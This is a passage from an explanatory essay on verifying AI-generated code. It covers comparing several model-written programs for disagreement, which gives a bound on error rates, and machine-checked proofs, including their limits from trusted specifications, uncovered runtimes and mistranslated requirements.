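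Side-by-side execution takes little effort once both versions run, but someone has to sort the intended differences from the mistakes. It doesn't catch faults copied from the old version, because the outputs match. It also requires an old version or a reference program, like the ones that exposed faults in MintEval's trading programs after an AI reviewer had accepted them.

### Several programs for one task

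If there is no old version to compare the code against, a model can write several new versions to compare with each other. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) had each of 16 models write ten programs for each of 590 short Python tasks. They ran all the programs for a task on generated inputs, 1,000 by default, and looked for disagreements.

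The method comes with a guarantee. Let E be the chance that a randomly chosen program gives the wrong output on a random input, and let I, the incoherence, be the chance that two independently chosen programs give different outputs. Then

I ≤ 2E

The two programs can differ only if at least one of them is wrong. Each has a chance E of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2E. The error rate is therefore at least half the rate of disagreement, which we can measure without knowing any correct answers. If pairs of programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the programs are wrong on at least 5% of inputs on average.

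Among tasks where at least one program was wrong, the programs disagreed on 69% in the MBPP benchmark and 66% in HumanEval. These percentages count tasks, although Valentin and colleagues describe the result as identifying about two-thirds of incorrect programs. A disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong, or whether all of them are.

Agreement between the programs was only moderate evidence that they were correct. On MBPP, the average error rate was 30% across all tasks and 19% on tasks where no disagreement appeared. On HumanEval, the corresponding rates were 11% and 5%. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the benchmarks, which can contain ambiguous descriptions or wrong reference programs.

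The main cost is paying a model to write the extra programs. These are the results for GPT-4o on MBPP's 426 tasks:

| Programs per task | Share of faulty tasks detected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | $1.76 |
| 10 | 72% | $8.81 |
| 50 | 81% | $43.95 |

Ten programs cost about two cents per task, which is cheap for a short function, but repeating the job ten times would be a serious expense for an agent that works for hours on one patch.

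Adding more inputs helped much less. Going from 100 to 10,000 raised detection on MBPP only from 68% to 74%, probably because no input can distinguish between programs that all make the same mistake. Suppose a model misreads a task with some probability, every misreading leads to the same wrong outputs, and all other programs are correct. For this case, the table gives the lowest error rate the guarantee could establish and the chance that ten programs would all agree.

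| Programs that misread the task | Error rate the guarantee can establish | Chance that all ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 25% | 0.2% |
| 80% | at least 16% | 11% |
| 99% | at least 1% | 90% |
| 100% | none | 100% |

The method therefore works better when a model is uncertain than when it makes the same mistake consistently, as the models in *Confident and Wrong* did in their patches. Using different models might help, but several of the independently written missile programs contained the same mistake about circles.

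Valentin and colleagues write that the method never gives a false alarm, which is true if every input has exactly one right output. With an ambiguous request such as "add error handling", two programs may differ and both be acceptable. Their disagreement would reveal the ambiguity, which is worth knowing about before anyone relies on either program.

### Machine-checked proof

All of these tests try a sample of inputs, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program in a precise mathematical language, and a person or a model writes a proof that the program has it. A small piece of software, the proof checker, then verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the checker catches mistakes in the proof and the agent has to try again.

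The method used to take too much labor for most software. The proof of seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of code, took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

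The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements about all inputs. Claude proved that 239 test programs built from the libraries would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Testing could not establish this, because even ten-byte inputs have about 10²⁴ possibilities, which would take nearly 40 million years to try at a billion per second.

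The guarantee covers only those 239 programs, so other parts of the same libraries may still have bugs. It assumes that the programs do one thing at a time and have a fixed amount of memory, and it relies on mathematical models of Linux and of RISC-V processors. Claude had to patch bugs in some of the libraries, including bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it could not prove every target it tried.

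The proofs are 180 million lines long according to Smith (2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*) and a billion according to Keles (2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). A checker verifies the proofs, so nobody has to read them, but people do have to trust the stated properties and the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties that the proof covers instead of calling software "formally verified".

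Which silent errors a proof rules out depends on the property it proves. Claude could prove that the faulty averaging program always exits normally on a non-empty list, and the program could still return the wrong average. A proof of memory safety rules out some silent errors, since a program in a language like C can read past the end of a list and continue with whatever data is there. But it does not show that a library's answers are right, except where an assertion in the test checks them.

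*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went beyond crashes and proved properties that users of the messaging app Signal care about, such as authentication and the secrecy of earlier messages if someone later steals a key. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the requirements and define how the processor behaves. A mistake in those lines could make the whole proof misleading.

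Errors can also be in code that a proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Random testing found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The bug was in the Lean runtime, supporting software that the program needs in order to run but that the proof did not cover.

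A proof also cannot show that the stated requirement is what the user intended. Suppose the only requirement for a sorting function is that no item in the result is larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof checker will accept the proof because it checks only against the stated requirement.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a subtler example. A model had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 5 × 9 = 45). The model's translation specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The added condition looks harmless because formal statements often specify what kind of number a letter stands for.

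An AI model can also describe a familiar design instead of the actual program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database etcd uses a method called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the version in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI models scored near 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the real program. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results to find some of the differences. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise it still needs, but these examples don't depend on trusting them.

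As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work is in deciding what to prove. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real application, a complete formal requirement is often longer and harder to write than the program itself. The shop's delivery rule takes one line, and the shopkeeper can confirm it. A requirement for the whole shop would also have to cover refunds, discounts, addresses that do not exist and two customers trying to buy the last item at once. If its author forgot refunds, a program that mishandled them could still have a complete and valid proof.
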